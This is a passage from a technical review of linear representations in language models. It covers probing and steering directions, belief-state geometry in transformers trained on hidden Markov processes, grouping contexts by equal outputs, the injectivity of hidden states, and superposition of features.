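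Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, later compared probing and steering in the middle of the network as well as at the end. They built a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The range ran from a direction that discounts variation within each class, as a good readout does, to the plain difference between the class averages. They compared steering effects at equal side effects, measured by how much each intervention changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. These directions were computed from a formula, and probes trained in other ways could behave differently. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a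 27 to 56 percent stronger steering effect than the plain difference, although the advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

### A transformer with a non-linear head

If linear readouts force hidden states into linear form, the hidden states of a model without one should be free to take another form. Saurez and colleagues tested this on modular division, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit p. With p = 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. They trained a two-layer transformer with p = 97, using a small non-linear network as the final classifier instead of the usual unembedding. They also fitted a linear probe to the same hidden states, without letting it affect the transformer's training.

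The non-linear head reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems, while the linear probe reached only about 20 percent. The probe still did better than random guessing among 97 answers, which would give about 1 percent. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular arithmetic often arrange the numbers in a circle, which lets them add by rotating. Saurez and colleagues found no such circle in the run where the probe failed. In runs with other random starting points, the circle did appear and the linear probe succeeded too.

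The experiment shows that a network can solve a task without making the answer linearly decodable from the hidden states that enter its head. It gives little evidence about whether linear heads cause linear structure. A model with a linear head and 95 percent accuracy would pass the probe test automatically, because its head is a linear probe with that accuracy. The non-linear head also ends in a linear layer, so changing the head moved the point where the answer had to be linearly decodable from the hidden states entering the head to the neurons inside it.

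The runs with a circle are also a problem for the architectural explanation. These models developed the structure without a linear head, so something in the task or the training must favour it.

### Architecture or training

The main rival explanation starts from training. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) models text as the product of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

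Suppose the odds of a female word over a male one are the same for royalty as for everyone else, and the model has learned these odds. Then h · (u_queen − u_king) equals h · (u_woman − u_man) for the hidden state h of every context that leaves gender open. So any difference between the vectors u_queen − u_king and u_woman − u_man must be orthogonal to all those hidden states. The algebra is the same as in step 1 of the theorem, with hidden states and readouts swapped.

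Equal odds are a strong assumption for real text, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Some contexts settle the gender, so the wrong word should get a probability near zero. Softmax approaches zero only as the gap between scores grows without limit, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. For a simplified part of this problem, with the hidden states held fixed, they prove that gradient descent turns all the female-minus-male differences towards the same direction. If the hidden states are trained too, and start out suitably arranged, the reading and writing directions also line up. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between such differences was at least 0.97. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite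 ones.) The alignment in LLaMA-2 was weaker.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is not specific to the choice of architecture. But their model computes token scores as dot products between a hidden state and a token's vector, so their explanation relies on a linear readout, as the theorem does. The larger difference is that they explain why the same change in meaning moves hidden states in parallel directions, which is a stronger property than the decodability that the theorem explains. Suppose that two texts about no country both have the state (0, 0), and that adding a mention of France moves one to (1, 5) and the other to (1, −3). The direction (1, 0) detects the mention of France perfectly, but the two displacements are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.87. The theorem allows this, while Jiang and colleagues give a reason why training would tend to remove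 it.

Recent work keeps the linear readout and varies other things. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analysed a two-layer network without non-linearities, trained on examples that differ in shape and colour. They derived how parallel the square-minus-circle difference for red shapes ends up to the one for blue shapes. The final cosine similarity is

(1 − r) / (1 + r), with r = √(ν_x ν_y).

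Here ν_x compares the variation in the inputs that comes from the interaction of shape and colour with the variation that comes from shape alone, and ν_y does the same for the targets. If both are 0.25, then r = 0.25 and the similarity is 0.6. If the targets contain no interaction, r is 0 and the differences become exactly parallel. So networks with the same linear readout can reach quite different geometries, depending on the data and the task. Yang and colleagues also found that extra layers make the differences more parallel and that the size of the initial weights limits how parallel they get during training. In an image network trained on coloured shapes, the similarity did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1.

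Decodability may need little explanation, because a linear readout can recover nearly anything about the inputs from a large enough collection of random non-linear functions of them. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through 256 random waves and then through a small network with random weights. With about 100 neurons in this untrained network, a linear probe could recover the two numbers almost perfectly.

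They then trained networks of this kind to recover the two numbers through a linear readout. With 1,024 neurons, the readout was perfect with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also predicted the network's features from the two numbers, which accounted for 99 percent of the features' variation with weight decay, 78 percent without it and about 20 percent in the untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues' explanation is that a readout needs large weights to extract something from a direction in which the features hardly vary, so penalizing large weights pushes the two numbers into the directions in which the features vary most.

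The statistics of the training text seem to matter as well. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B by Merullo and colleagues. In these models, relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, had a linear form, while relations between words that rarely occur together, such as companies and their chief executives, did not. Architecture alone cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of relation pass through the same attention heads and unembedding, but the study doesn't establish that frequency is the cause. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, cite controlled experiments in which Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear representation of truth can similarly arise just because true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

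This evidence favours training and data as the explanation for the geometry that researchers find. The architecture only requires the final hidden state to give the right tokens high scores through a linear map. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collected, non-linear representations appeared most often in the last layer, even though this requirement might lead one to expect the clearest linear structure just before the unembedding. A more decisive test would be to train the same language model on the same text with a linear and a non-linear head, and compare the two at every layer. None of these studies does that, and two of the most informative ones use small artificial networks.

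### Attention scores and feedforward layers

The theorem covers the OV map and the unembedding, but a transformer also reads its hidden states in other ways. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in QK scores, which determine where an attention head copies from, may not have the same invariance. Before the softmax, the score between positions i and j is

h_i · (M h_j), with M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_head.

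For a fixed h_i, this is a weighted sum of the numbers in h_j. But the weights depend on h_i, so they change from one context to the next, and the theorem requires the same weights for every context.

Such a score can detect properties that no fixed weighted sum can. Suppose each state contains a number that is 1 for France and −1 for South Korea. The product of the two numbers is 1 if both positions concern the same country and −1 if they don't. A weighted sum of the two numbers, with weights p and q, would have to be equal in the two matching cases, so p + q = −p − q, and equal in the two mismatching cases, so p − q = −p + q. Both equations hold only if p and q are zero, which makes the sum zero in every case.

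Feedforward layers begin with linear readouts, since each neuron computes a weighted sum of the hidden state before applying its non-linear function. Garg and colleagues therefore describe the neurons of the next layer as linear probes. But the layer can combine the neurons' outputs into a feature that was not linearly decodable before. Let a be 1 if a text is about France and b be 1 if it is about bananas, with each 0 otherwise, and suppose the hidden state is (a, b). The feature "about exactly one of the two" should be 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No linear readout can compute this, even with an added constant. The first two states and the last two both sum to (1, 1), so the readouts of each pair would have the same total, but the feature requires totals of 2 and 0. Two ReLU neurons can compute it, one taking a − b and the other b − a, with negative results set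 to zero. Their sum is correct in all four cases. Once the layer adds that sum to the residual stream along a separate direction, later layers can read it linearly.

Garg and colleagues give another reason to think that feedforward layers do more than read off one feature per neuron. They prove that the number of linearly readable features in a layer can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, whereas a next layer with d_2 neurons can apply only d_2 linear probes.

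## What is lost when contexts are grouped by equal outputs

Under the readout theorem, two contexts with equal readouts have hidden states that differ only at right angles to w. Saurez and colleagues describe this as a fact about "contexts requiring identical outputs". A reader could easily go from this to the rule that two texts share a feature if they lead to the same output. This relation, output equivalence, has different meanings depending on what counts as the output. The table lists four possibilities.

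| What must be equal | Two contexts that match | What can still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One readout, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Seoul" | "Bananas are" and "Two plus two makes", if neither favours either city | The most likely next token |
| The most likely next token | "The capital of France is" and "The Trojan prince who carried off Helen was" | The probabilities of the other tokens |
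| The next-token distribution | "01" and "10" in the Zero-One-Random process, described below | The tokens after the next one |
| The distribution over all continuations | "01" and "001" in the same process | Only the past |

The list runs roughly from coarse to fine. If all continuations have equal probabilities after two contexts, so do all next tokens. Next-token probabilities determine the most likely token and the difference between any two token scores, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. But contexts with the same most likely token can differ in the readout, since the model may favour "Paris" over "Seoul" by a different margin in each. Readouts from earlier layers don't fit into this order, because they can separate two contexts even when the model's predictions are the same.

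### "Paris" as an answer and France as a subject

Suppose a researcher groups prompts by the model's most likely next token. The "Paris" group will contain "The capital of France is", but also a prompt about the Trojan prince Paris, which has nothing to do with France. "The currency of France is the" leads to "euro" and "The official language of France is" leads to "French", so three prompts about France end up in three groups. The "euro" group also contains "The currency of Germany is the".

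A probe trained on these labels could still do very well at the last layer, since the unembedding is a linear probe for the most likely token. We would learn from the probe's success only that the model was about to produce "Paris", which we already knew from the labels.

Comparing whole next-token distributions would probably separate the Trojan prince from the French capital, since the next most likely tokens would be names of other Trojans in one case and other French cities in the other. But a finer comparison can only split groups, so it can't put France's capital and its currency together. It may also separate "France's capital is" from "The capital of France is" over small differences in probability.

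Some false matches would also remain. At "France" in "The capital of France is", the most likely next token is "is", and the same is true at "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is". The country only makes a difference one token later, but the answer depends on the hidden state at the country's name. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one model's state at "Germany" with a rotated and rescaled state that another model had computed at "France", which could change the answer from "Berlin" to "Paris".

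### The same next token, different futures

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses an artificial process that shows this problem exactly. The Zero-One-Random process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. It is a hidden Markov model, so it moves between states and emits a token with each move, and an observer sees only the tokens. State Z emits the fixed 0, state O emits the fixed 1, and state R emits the random bit. These are states of the process that generates the text, not the hidden states of a transformer.

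An observer who knows the cycle, but not where in the cycle the text began, starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. Such a list of probabilities is a belief state. Suppose the first token is 1. It came either from O, which always emits a 1, or from R, which does so half the time, so O is twice as likely. The process has therefore moved on to R with probability 2/3 or to Z with probability 1/3. If the next token is 0, it came from R with weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 or from Z with weight 1/3. These are equal, so the process is now in Z or O with equal probability. In general, the update is

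η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where η is the belief state written as a row, x is the new token, and entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that state i emits x and moves to state j. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, which makes the denominator the total probability of x.

| Text so far | Probabilities of Z, O, R | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after that is 0 |
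| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

After "01", the process must be in R, so the next token is a random bit and the one after it is always 0. After "10", the process may be in Z, in which case the next two tokens are 0 and 1, or in O, in which case they are 1 and a random bit. The probability that the second of these tokens is 0 is therefore 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

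An observer who remembered only the next-token distribution would treat "01" and "10" as the same. Suppose the next token is 0. The text is now either "010", which is always followed by 0, or "100", which is always followed by 1. Both texts are equally common, so the observer can only guess what follows, although the full text determines it. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that remembering only next-token distributions is not enough in general, because merging two histories that have the same next-token distribution can make some later prediction worse.

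### Predictive equivalence

Comparing all continuations avoids the problem. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, count two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities to every possible future. They call the resulting groups causal states, although the definition involves only probabilities and no interventions. For processes whose statistics don't change over time, they state three results:

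- Someone who knows only the causal state can predict the future as well as someone who knows the entire history.
- No other grouping that predicts equally well needs less memory, measured by the average uncertainty about which group the history is in.
- Any other grouping that predicts equally well only divides the causal states further, apart from histories with zero probability.

An observer who has worked out where the Zero-One-Random process is in its cycle needs to remember only which of three states comes next. This takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, however long the text becomes. Riechers and colleagues' version of the definition also compares histories of different lengths, so "01" and "001" are equivalent because both leave the process in R.

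Two histories with the same belief state are always predictively equivalent. Predictively equivalent histories can have different belief states if the description of the process is redundant, for instance if it contains two states with identical futures. Being unsure which of those two states the process is in would not make the observer any less sure about the text.

There is a strong case for grouping contexts by output if the aim is to predict text and the output includes everything that could follow. This grouping also gives an objective test of whether a distinction matters, since it doesn't rely on a list of human concepts.

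### Whether a transformer has to keep the distinction

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a single internal state. If its state is the same after "01" as after "10", it can't later tell which it read, so it must give the two different states to predict the next token well. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens from every new position, so this argument doesn't apply directly to any one of its hidden states.

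Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that the vector entering the output head can lack the distinction even if every prediction is perfect. Their counterexample has only two texts, ACA and BCB, which are equally common. An encoder turns each beginning of a text into a vector, and the output head turns the vector into a prediction:

| Text so far | Vector | Prediction |
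| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (−1, −1) | A or B, equally likely |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

No model could do better, because the first token is equally likely to be A or B and all later predictions are certain and correct. But the vectors for "A" and "B" are the same, so that vector alone can't be used to tell whether the text will end in A or B. The encoder can still predict the ending because it uses the first token again as input when it computes the vector for "AC".

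In a transformer, this kind of merger can only happen late in the network. To predict the last letter, an attention head has to copy information about the first letter from an earlier position, so some earlier layer must have different hidden states for A and B. The final layer at the first position can drop the difference, because only the unembedding reads that layer's output.

Predicting several tokens ahead doesn't necessarily help. In another example by Hu and colleagues, the possible texts are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, so D means that the next letter appears twice and S means that it changes. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B. A model that predicts the two positions separately can therefore give D and S the same vector, although they share no complete continuation. Hu and colleagues propose adding a second encoder that reads the text backwards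 from the end, and training the model to predict both the next token and the previous one. They prove that with perfect training, the forward vector must contain the full belief state.

While these counterexamples concern what a model could do, Shai and colleagues studied what trained transformers actually do, in experiments that started the current line of work on belief states in language models. They trained small transformers on text from known hidden Markov models, calculated the ideal observer's belief state for every input, and fitted a linear map with an offset from the residual stream to these belief states.

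For a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The linear map recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers in the final hidden state. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted on 20 percent of the inputs also recovered it on the rest. When the belief states were shuffled among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. But in Mess3, next-token probabilities preserve the pattern of distances between belief states, so the result doesn't show whether the model kept any information beyond its next-token prediction.

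Their other main process, Random-Random-XOR, does test this. It emits two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer has 36 possible belief states, many of which have the same next-token distribution. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the transformer's representations of each pair of belief states. Distances between the true belief states predicted these distances with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), while distances between next-token distributions predicted them with an R² of only 0.31.

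The comparison somewhat favours belief states, because the researchers had fitted the linear map to them. It shows that one can read the distinctions from the model, but not that they dominate its hidden states. Kutluozen and colleagues showed that a large enough set of random features can make almost anything decodable. That is unlikely to fully explain the result here, because the fit's error fell as the transformer's predictions improved.

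Shai and colleagues found the 36 belief states with a linear map only when they joined the hidden states from all layers into one vector. No single layer, including the final one, was enough. The working definition above names one layer, so by that definition the belief state of this process is not linearly decodable anywhere in the model. The model can still use the information, since attention heads in different layers read different hidden states, but no single head reads them all.

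The loss in the final layer would be expected if that layer keeps mainly the information needed to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues, who found that hidden states in the intermediate layers gave the most accurate predictions of tokens further ahead. This may partly explain why linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle of the network in experiments on other features.

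Perfect prediction doesn't require a linear representation either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Gradient descent did find a linear solution, which further suggests that training, and not just the architecture, shapes the geometry.

### Belief states in language models

The processes in these experiments have three to five states and two or three tokens. A complete belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could hold only a compressed version. Nobody can calculate the true belief state for ordinary text, so it is hard to check what the compression leaves out.

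One way around this is to give a pre-trained language model text from a small artificial process. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* reports that language models approach the best possible accuracy on such sequences from the prompt alone. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Balcells and colleagues that found belief states inside open language models given text from a hidden Markov process that was new to them. The belief states included distinctions that make no difference to the next token, and interventions showed that the models use the belief states.

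Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on three Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The R² of the best probe for the belief state changed by at most 0.05. For the distinctions that don't affect the next token, it changed by at most 0.06, with three exceptions in the smallest model.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered a teacher model's writing according to a hidden process with eight states arranged in a ring, then trained a student model on the text. A linear readout of the student's hidden states recovered the beliefs of an ideal observer, although the student never had access to the teacher's internals. However, a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, but had not learned how one state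 leads to another, had an R² within about 0.08 of the student's. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current state from the text, and only a small part from learning how the process moves.

### When training changes which contexts share an output

Output equivalence also depends on how a model uses its hidden states, and further training can change that without removing information from them. For example, a model asked to name a country may be allowed to answer either "Germany" or "Allemagne", and at first it prefers "Allemagne" in French text and "Germany" in English text. If further training teaches it to ignore the language when choosing between the names, French and English versions of a question will lead to the same output, but the language may be as easy to decode from the hidden states as before.

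Li and colleagues studied this in hidden Markov worlds where the process state combines a task variable, which determines the reward, with a nuisance variable, which doesn't. In the example, the country is the task variable and the language is the nuisance variable. They define a reward quotient, which groups belief states with the same expected reward for every action, and a causal quotient, which groups histories after which the model gives the same probabilities to its possible decisions. The causal quotient is therefore a form of output equivalence, and one can test whether histories belong in the same group by changing the history and observing the decision.

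Three measurements tracked the nuisance variable: how well a linear probe could recover it, how strongly decisions depended on it, and how much of the variation in the hidden states it accounted for. The second measurement involved exchanging pairs of histories with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols. A distinction is "erased" if a probe can no longer recover it, "rerouted" if a probe can still recover it but decisions no longer depend on it, and "rescaled" if a probe can still recover it and decisions still depend on it, but it accounts for less of the variation.

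In small transformers, supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, mostly reduced how much decisions depended on the nuisance variable rather than erasing the variable. The part of the variable that affects the next token kept 98% of its original decodability, but decisions kept only 15% of their original dependence on the variable. The same network's ordinary next-token predictions still depended on it. Whether a model "uses" a feature can therefore depend on which of its outputs is considered.

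Reinforcement learning with an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, gave a different result. The best policy under such a penalty is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(q(a)/β),

where π₀(a) is the original probability of answer a, q(a) is its expected reward and β is the strength of the anchor. If "Germany" and "Allemagne" have the same expected reward, the exponential multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. A model that originally preferred "Allemagne" by nine to one in French text will continue to do so. With β = 1, anchored training reached the same reward as supervised fine-tuning, but decisions kept their full original dependence on the nuisance variable. From the reward alone, one could not have told the two models apart.

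Real erasure appeared only when Li and colleagues trained for ten times as long with strong weight decay, and only for distinctions that neither the training objective nor next-token prediction required. In those runs, the decodability of the part that doesn't affect the next token fell to between 0.1% and 1.2% of its original value.

Information can also become hard to use while remaining decodable. In some networks, the variation due to the nuisance variable had shrunk by a factor of 200. An unrestricted linear probe still recovered the variable with an R² of 0.93, but training a new readout by gradient descent took as many steps as it did on an untrained network. Because the variation is so small, the type of probe also matters. When the researchers shrank this part of the hidden states to 3 percent of its size, ordinary least squares still reached an R² of 0.954, while a probe with a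 penalty on large weights fell to 0.139.

The anchor also had this effect in two Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Without an anchor, their preferences among equally rewarded letters became 10 to 20 times stronger in log-odds. With an anchor, the preferences first overshot and then returned to those of the original model. In the small transformers without an anchor, the preferences in most worlds collapsed onto a single token per group, and Li and colleagues can't explain why the two systems moved in opposite directions. Their language-model tests used artificial sequences, so the size of these effects in ordinary post-training is unknown.

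### Prompts almost never share a hidden state

If equal outputs are too coarse, contexts can be grouped by equal hidden states instead, but this puts nearly every text in a group of its own. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts to a standard transformer language model have different hidden states at their last token with probability one.

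The proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights. Because the parts of the network are smooth, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. For any two prompts, some weights give different hidden states, so the function is zero only on a set with no volume. Random initial weights have zero probability of being in that set, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it in any finite number of steps.

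The proof doesn't cover every case. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other doesn't change the hidden state. Rounding numbers to low precision can also make different prompts produce the same state, as can activation functions that are not smooth, such as ReLU. But Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. They also recovered the exact text of prompts from the hidden states in one layer by trying tokens at each position until one produced the observed state.

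"France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" can't have the same hidden state in any realistic model. They can share only part of the state, such as its projection onto a line or plane, or the value of a readout. A feature defined as the entire hidden state would therefore almost certainly fail even the weak shared-context condition.

Grouping contexts by exactly equal next-token distributions has the same problem. If the unembedding has rank d, different final states give different token scores, and so different probabilities unless all the scores differ by the same amount. Two prompts in a real language model will therefore hardly ever have exactly the same next-token distribution, however similar their meaning. Grouping contexts by the most likely token still produces large groups, because there is at most one group per token.

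Allowing a small tolerance helps, but it no longer gives well-defined groups. If readouts count as equal when they are less than 1 apart, then 0 matches 0.6 and 0.6 matches 1.2, but 0 doesn't match 1.2, so someone has to decide where to draw the boundaries. The choice of what to compare matters more than the size of the tolerance. Riechers and colleagues point out that contexts with similar belief states can't differ much in their effect on the future. Similar next-token distributions don't ensure this, since in the Zero-One-Random process even contexts with identical distributions can have quite different continuations.

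### When equal outputs are the right test

For some purposes, contexts with the same output should have the same representation. Latent reasoning methods let a model pass vectors from one step to the next instead of writing out its intermediate reasoning. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid*, ask what such a vector must contain to replace the text. They call a space of "thought representations" valid if replacing the text with its vector leaves the probabilities of everything that follows unchanged, and if two contexts have the same vector exactly when they lead to the same distribution over outputs.

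The definition compares finished answers by meaning, not exact wording. If the question is whether 13 is prime, the answers "no smaller number above 1 divides it" and "it has no divisors except 1 and itself" should have the same vector, while "it is divisible by 3" should have a different one. If the question begins with an irrelevant sentence about who wrote *Hamlet*, the vector should not encode that sentence.

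Seddik and Fard prove that, for a finite set of inputs, validity is equivalent to four properties holding in their strongest form. The vector can stand in for the text (causality), contains only the information about the input that is needed for the output (minimality), differs when the meanings differ (separability), and stays the same when only the wording changes while still reflecting any uncertainty about the answer (stability). Of the six latent reasoning methods they tested, the three that needed no extra training failed on all four properties, and the three trained methods were generally better at replacing text. An ordinary last-token hidden state couldn't meet the exact requirement because, by Nikolaou and colleagues' result, each wording of an answer produces a different state.

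This definition suits a vector used for only one task. The output is a complete answer, so the definition doesn't merge contexts that agree only on the next token. But if the user then asks about *Hamlet*, answering requires the discarded sentence, and the output would have to include the rest of the conversation as well. The definition also bases meaning on the output alone, so a bare "Paris" means the same thing whether the question was about a capital or a Trojan prince.

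Even predictive equivalence, which takes every continuation into account, doesn't define the France feature. "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is the" both involve France, but their likely continuations differ, so they belong to different predictive groups. Shai and colleagues note that one belief state may involve several features and that the same feature may occur in many belief states. We can use predictive equivalence to tell whether a feature is worth keeping. After a marker that ends one document and begins an unrelated one, the country discussed in the earlier document no longer affects the text. An ideal predictor can drop that information, although some trace of it will almost certainly remain in the hidden state, where a probe might find it.

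The feature's values therefore have to be defined by something other than the model's outputs, and a test of the readout has to vary country and answer separately. A simple way to do this is to ask for the capital and the currency of both France and Germany. Both countries use the euro, so a readout that differs between them on the currency question isn't just tracking the answer. A readout for France should also give the same value for "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is the", even though the answers are "Paris" and "euro".

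## Superposition: more features than dimensions

The next token after "The capital of France is" depends on the country, on the sentence being about its capital, on the language of the text and on the grammar. Across all texts, a language model probably represents far more features than the few thousand dimensions of its hidden state. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores these features along overlapping directions. The overlap introduces errors into linear readouts, so features are decodable to varying degrees.

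### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all exactly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions are far more plentiful, as Garg and colleagues show with random vectors. Each vector has d entries, and each entry is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, which gives the vector length one. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs of m vectors shows that some choice of vectors keeps every overlap below μ as long as

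m < e^(dμ²/4).

For d = 4,096, this allows about 28,000 directions if overlaps can be up to 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if they can be up to 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. Doubling d squares the number of directions for a given overlap limit.

Now suppose the hidden state is a sum h = z_1 a_1 + … + z_m a_m, where a_j is the direction of feature j and z_j is its value in the text. Reading feature i along its own direction gives

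a_i · h = z_i + the sum of z_j (a_i · a_j) over all other features j.

The second part is interference from other features. An inactive feature has z_j = 0 and adds nothing, so overlap causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning that few are active in any one text. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/64. If 30 other features are active with value 1, their contributions partly cancel and the interference is typically about 0.09. If all 28,000 were active, it would be about 2.6, enough to obscure the feature's own value.

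*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. The single number is 1 for texts about France, −1 for texts about bananas, and 0 for texts about neither, so a positive number means France and a negative one means bananas. Mistakes occur only in texts about both, where the two contributions cancel. If each topic occurs independently with probability p, the expected squared error, added over both features, is 2p². Storing France alone and always answering "no" for bananas would give an error of p. When each topic occurs in one text in a hundred, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.01, but when p is above one half, sharing is worse.

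Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, with the feature directions forming opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues write in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) that sparse autoencoders grew out of this work, and that larger autoencoders often split a broad feature into narrower ones.

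### Three features at 120 degrees

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the triangle to fit three colours into a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Each pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2. The table gives the readouts for red, green and blue, in that order, followed by two attempts to correct them.

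| Colours present | Linear readouts | Negative readouts set to zero | Smallest readout subtracted, then multiplied by 2/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Red, and green at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, fully corrects the readout when only one colour is present. When red and green are both at full strength, the ReLU leaves only those two colours, but each has half its correct value. Doubling the results would fix this case but make the single colour's value twice as large as it should be. If green is weak, interference from red pushes green's readout below zero, and the ReLU removes it.

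The last column gives exact values whenever at most two colours are present. It is not a linear readout, because which of the three numbers is smallest depends on the input. In effect, the method finds the non-negative combination of colours with the smallest total that fits the hidden state. Even this method fails when all three colours are present, because different inputs can then have the same hidden state, and no decoder can tell them apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red of strength 1/3 has the same hidden state as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3.

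Choosing better readout directions wouldn't help either. The three colour directions add up to zero, so for any w the readouts of pure red, pure green and pure blue also add up to zero. A readout that gives 1 for red therefore can't give 0 for both of the others. More generally, among more than d directions in d dimensions, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, and an exact readout for that feature would have to give both 1 and 0 for the same vector. So if each feature can occur alone, and all can be absent, at most d of them can have exact linear readouts.

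This limit may not apply to features that can't vary so freely. If exactly one colour is always present, multiplying each readout by 2/3 and adding 1/3 gives 1 for that colour and 0 for the others. This is why K values need only K − 1 dimensions when exactly one of them is always present. Countries would meet this condition if every text were about exactly one country.

The equation in Saurez and colleagues' definition requires exact readouts in every context. If a model stores more than d features that vary freely, some of them can't be communicable in this sense, even if the model uses all of them. The working definition allows for superposition through a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, but the result then depends on how many features are active together in the texts chosen for the test. A France readout that works on "the country of the Eiffel Tower" could fail on a paragraph of news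 about France, where many more features are likely to be active.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a definition of superposition that separates the overlap from the question of whether anything can read the features. A set of features is in superposition if

1. the direction of every feature in the set has a non-zero dot product with that of at least one other, and
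2. a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

R² is 1 minus the decoder's mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature, so a decoder scores 0 if it does no better than always predicting the feature's average. A feature is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder reaches this R², and in *non-linear superposition* if only non-linear decoders do. The first clause excludes a case often mistaken for superposition, in which neurons respond to several features only because the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons.

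France and bananas are in non-linear superposition when they share a single line. Each topic contributes half the variance of the shared number, so the best linear decoder has an R² of 1/2 for each, however rare they are. A decoder that uses the sign has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 when each topic appears with probability p = 0.01. A researcher who relied on linear regression could therefore conclude that the model had largely lost both features, even though a non-linear decoder can recover them almost perfectly.

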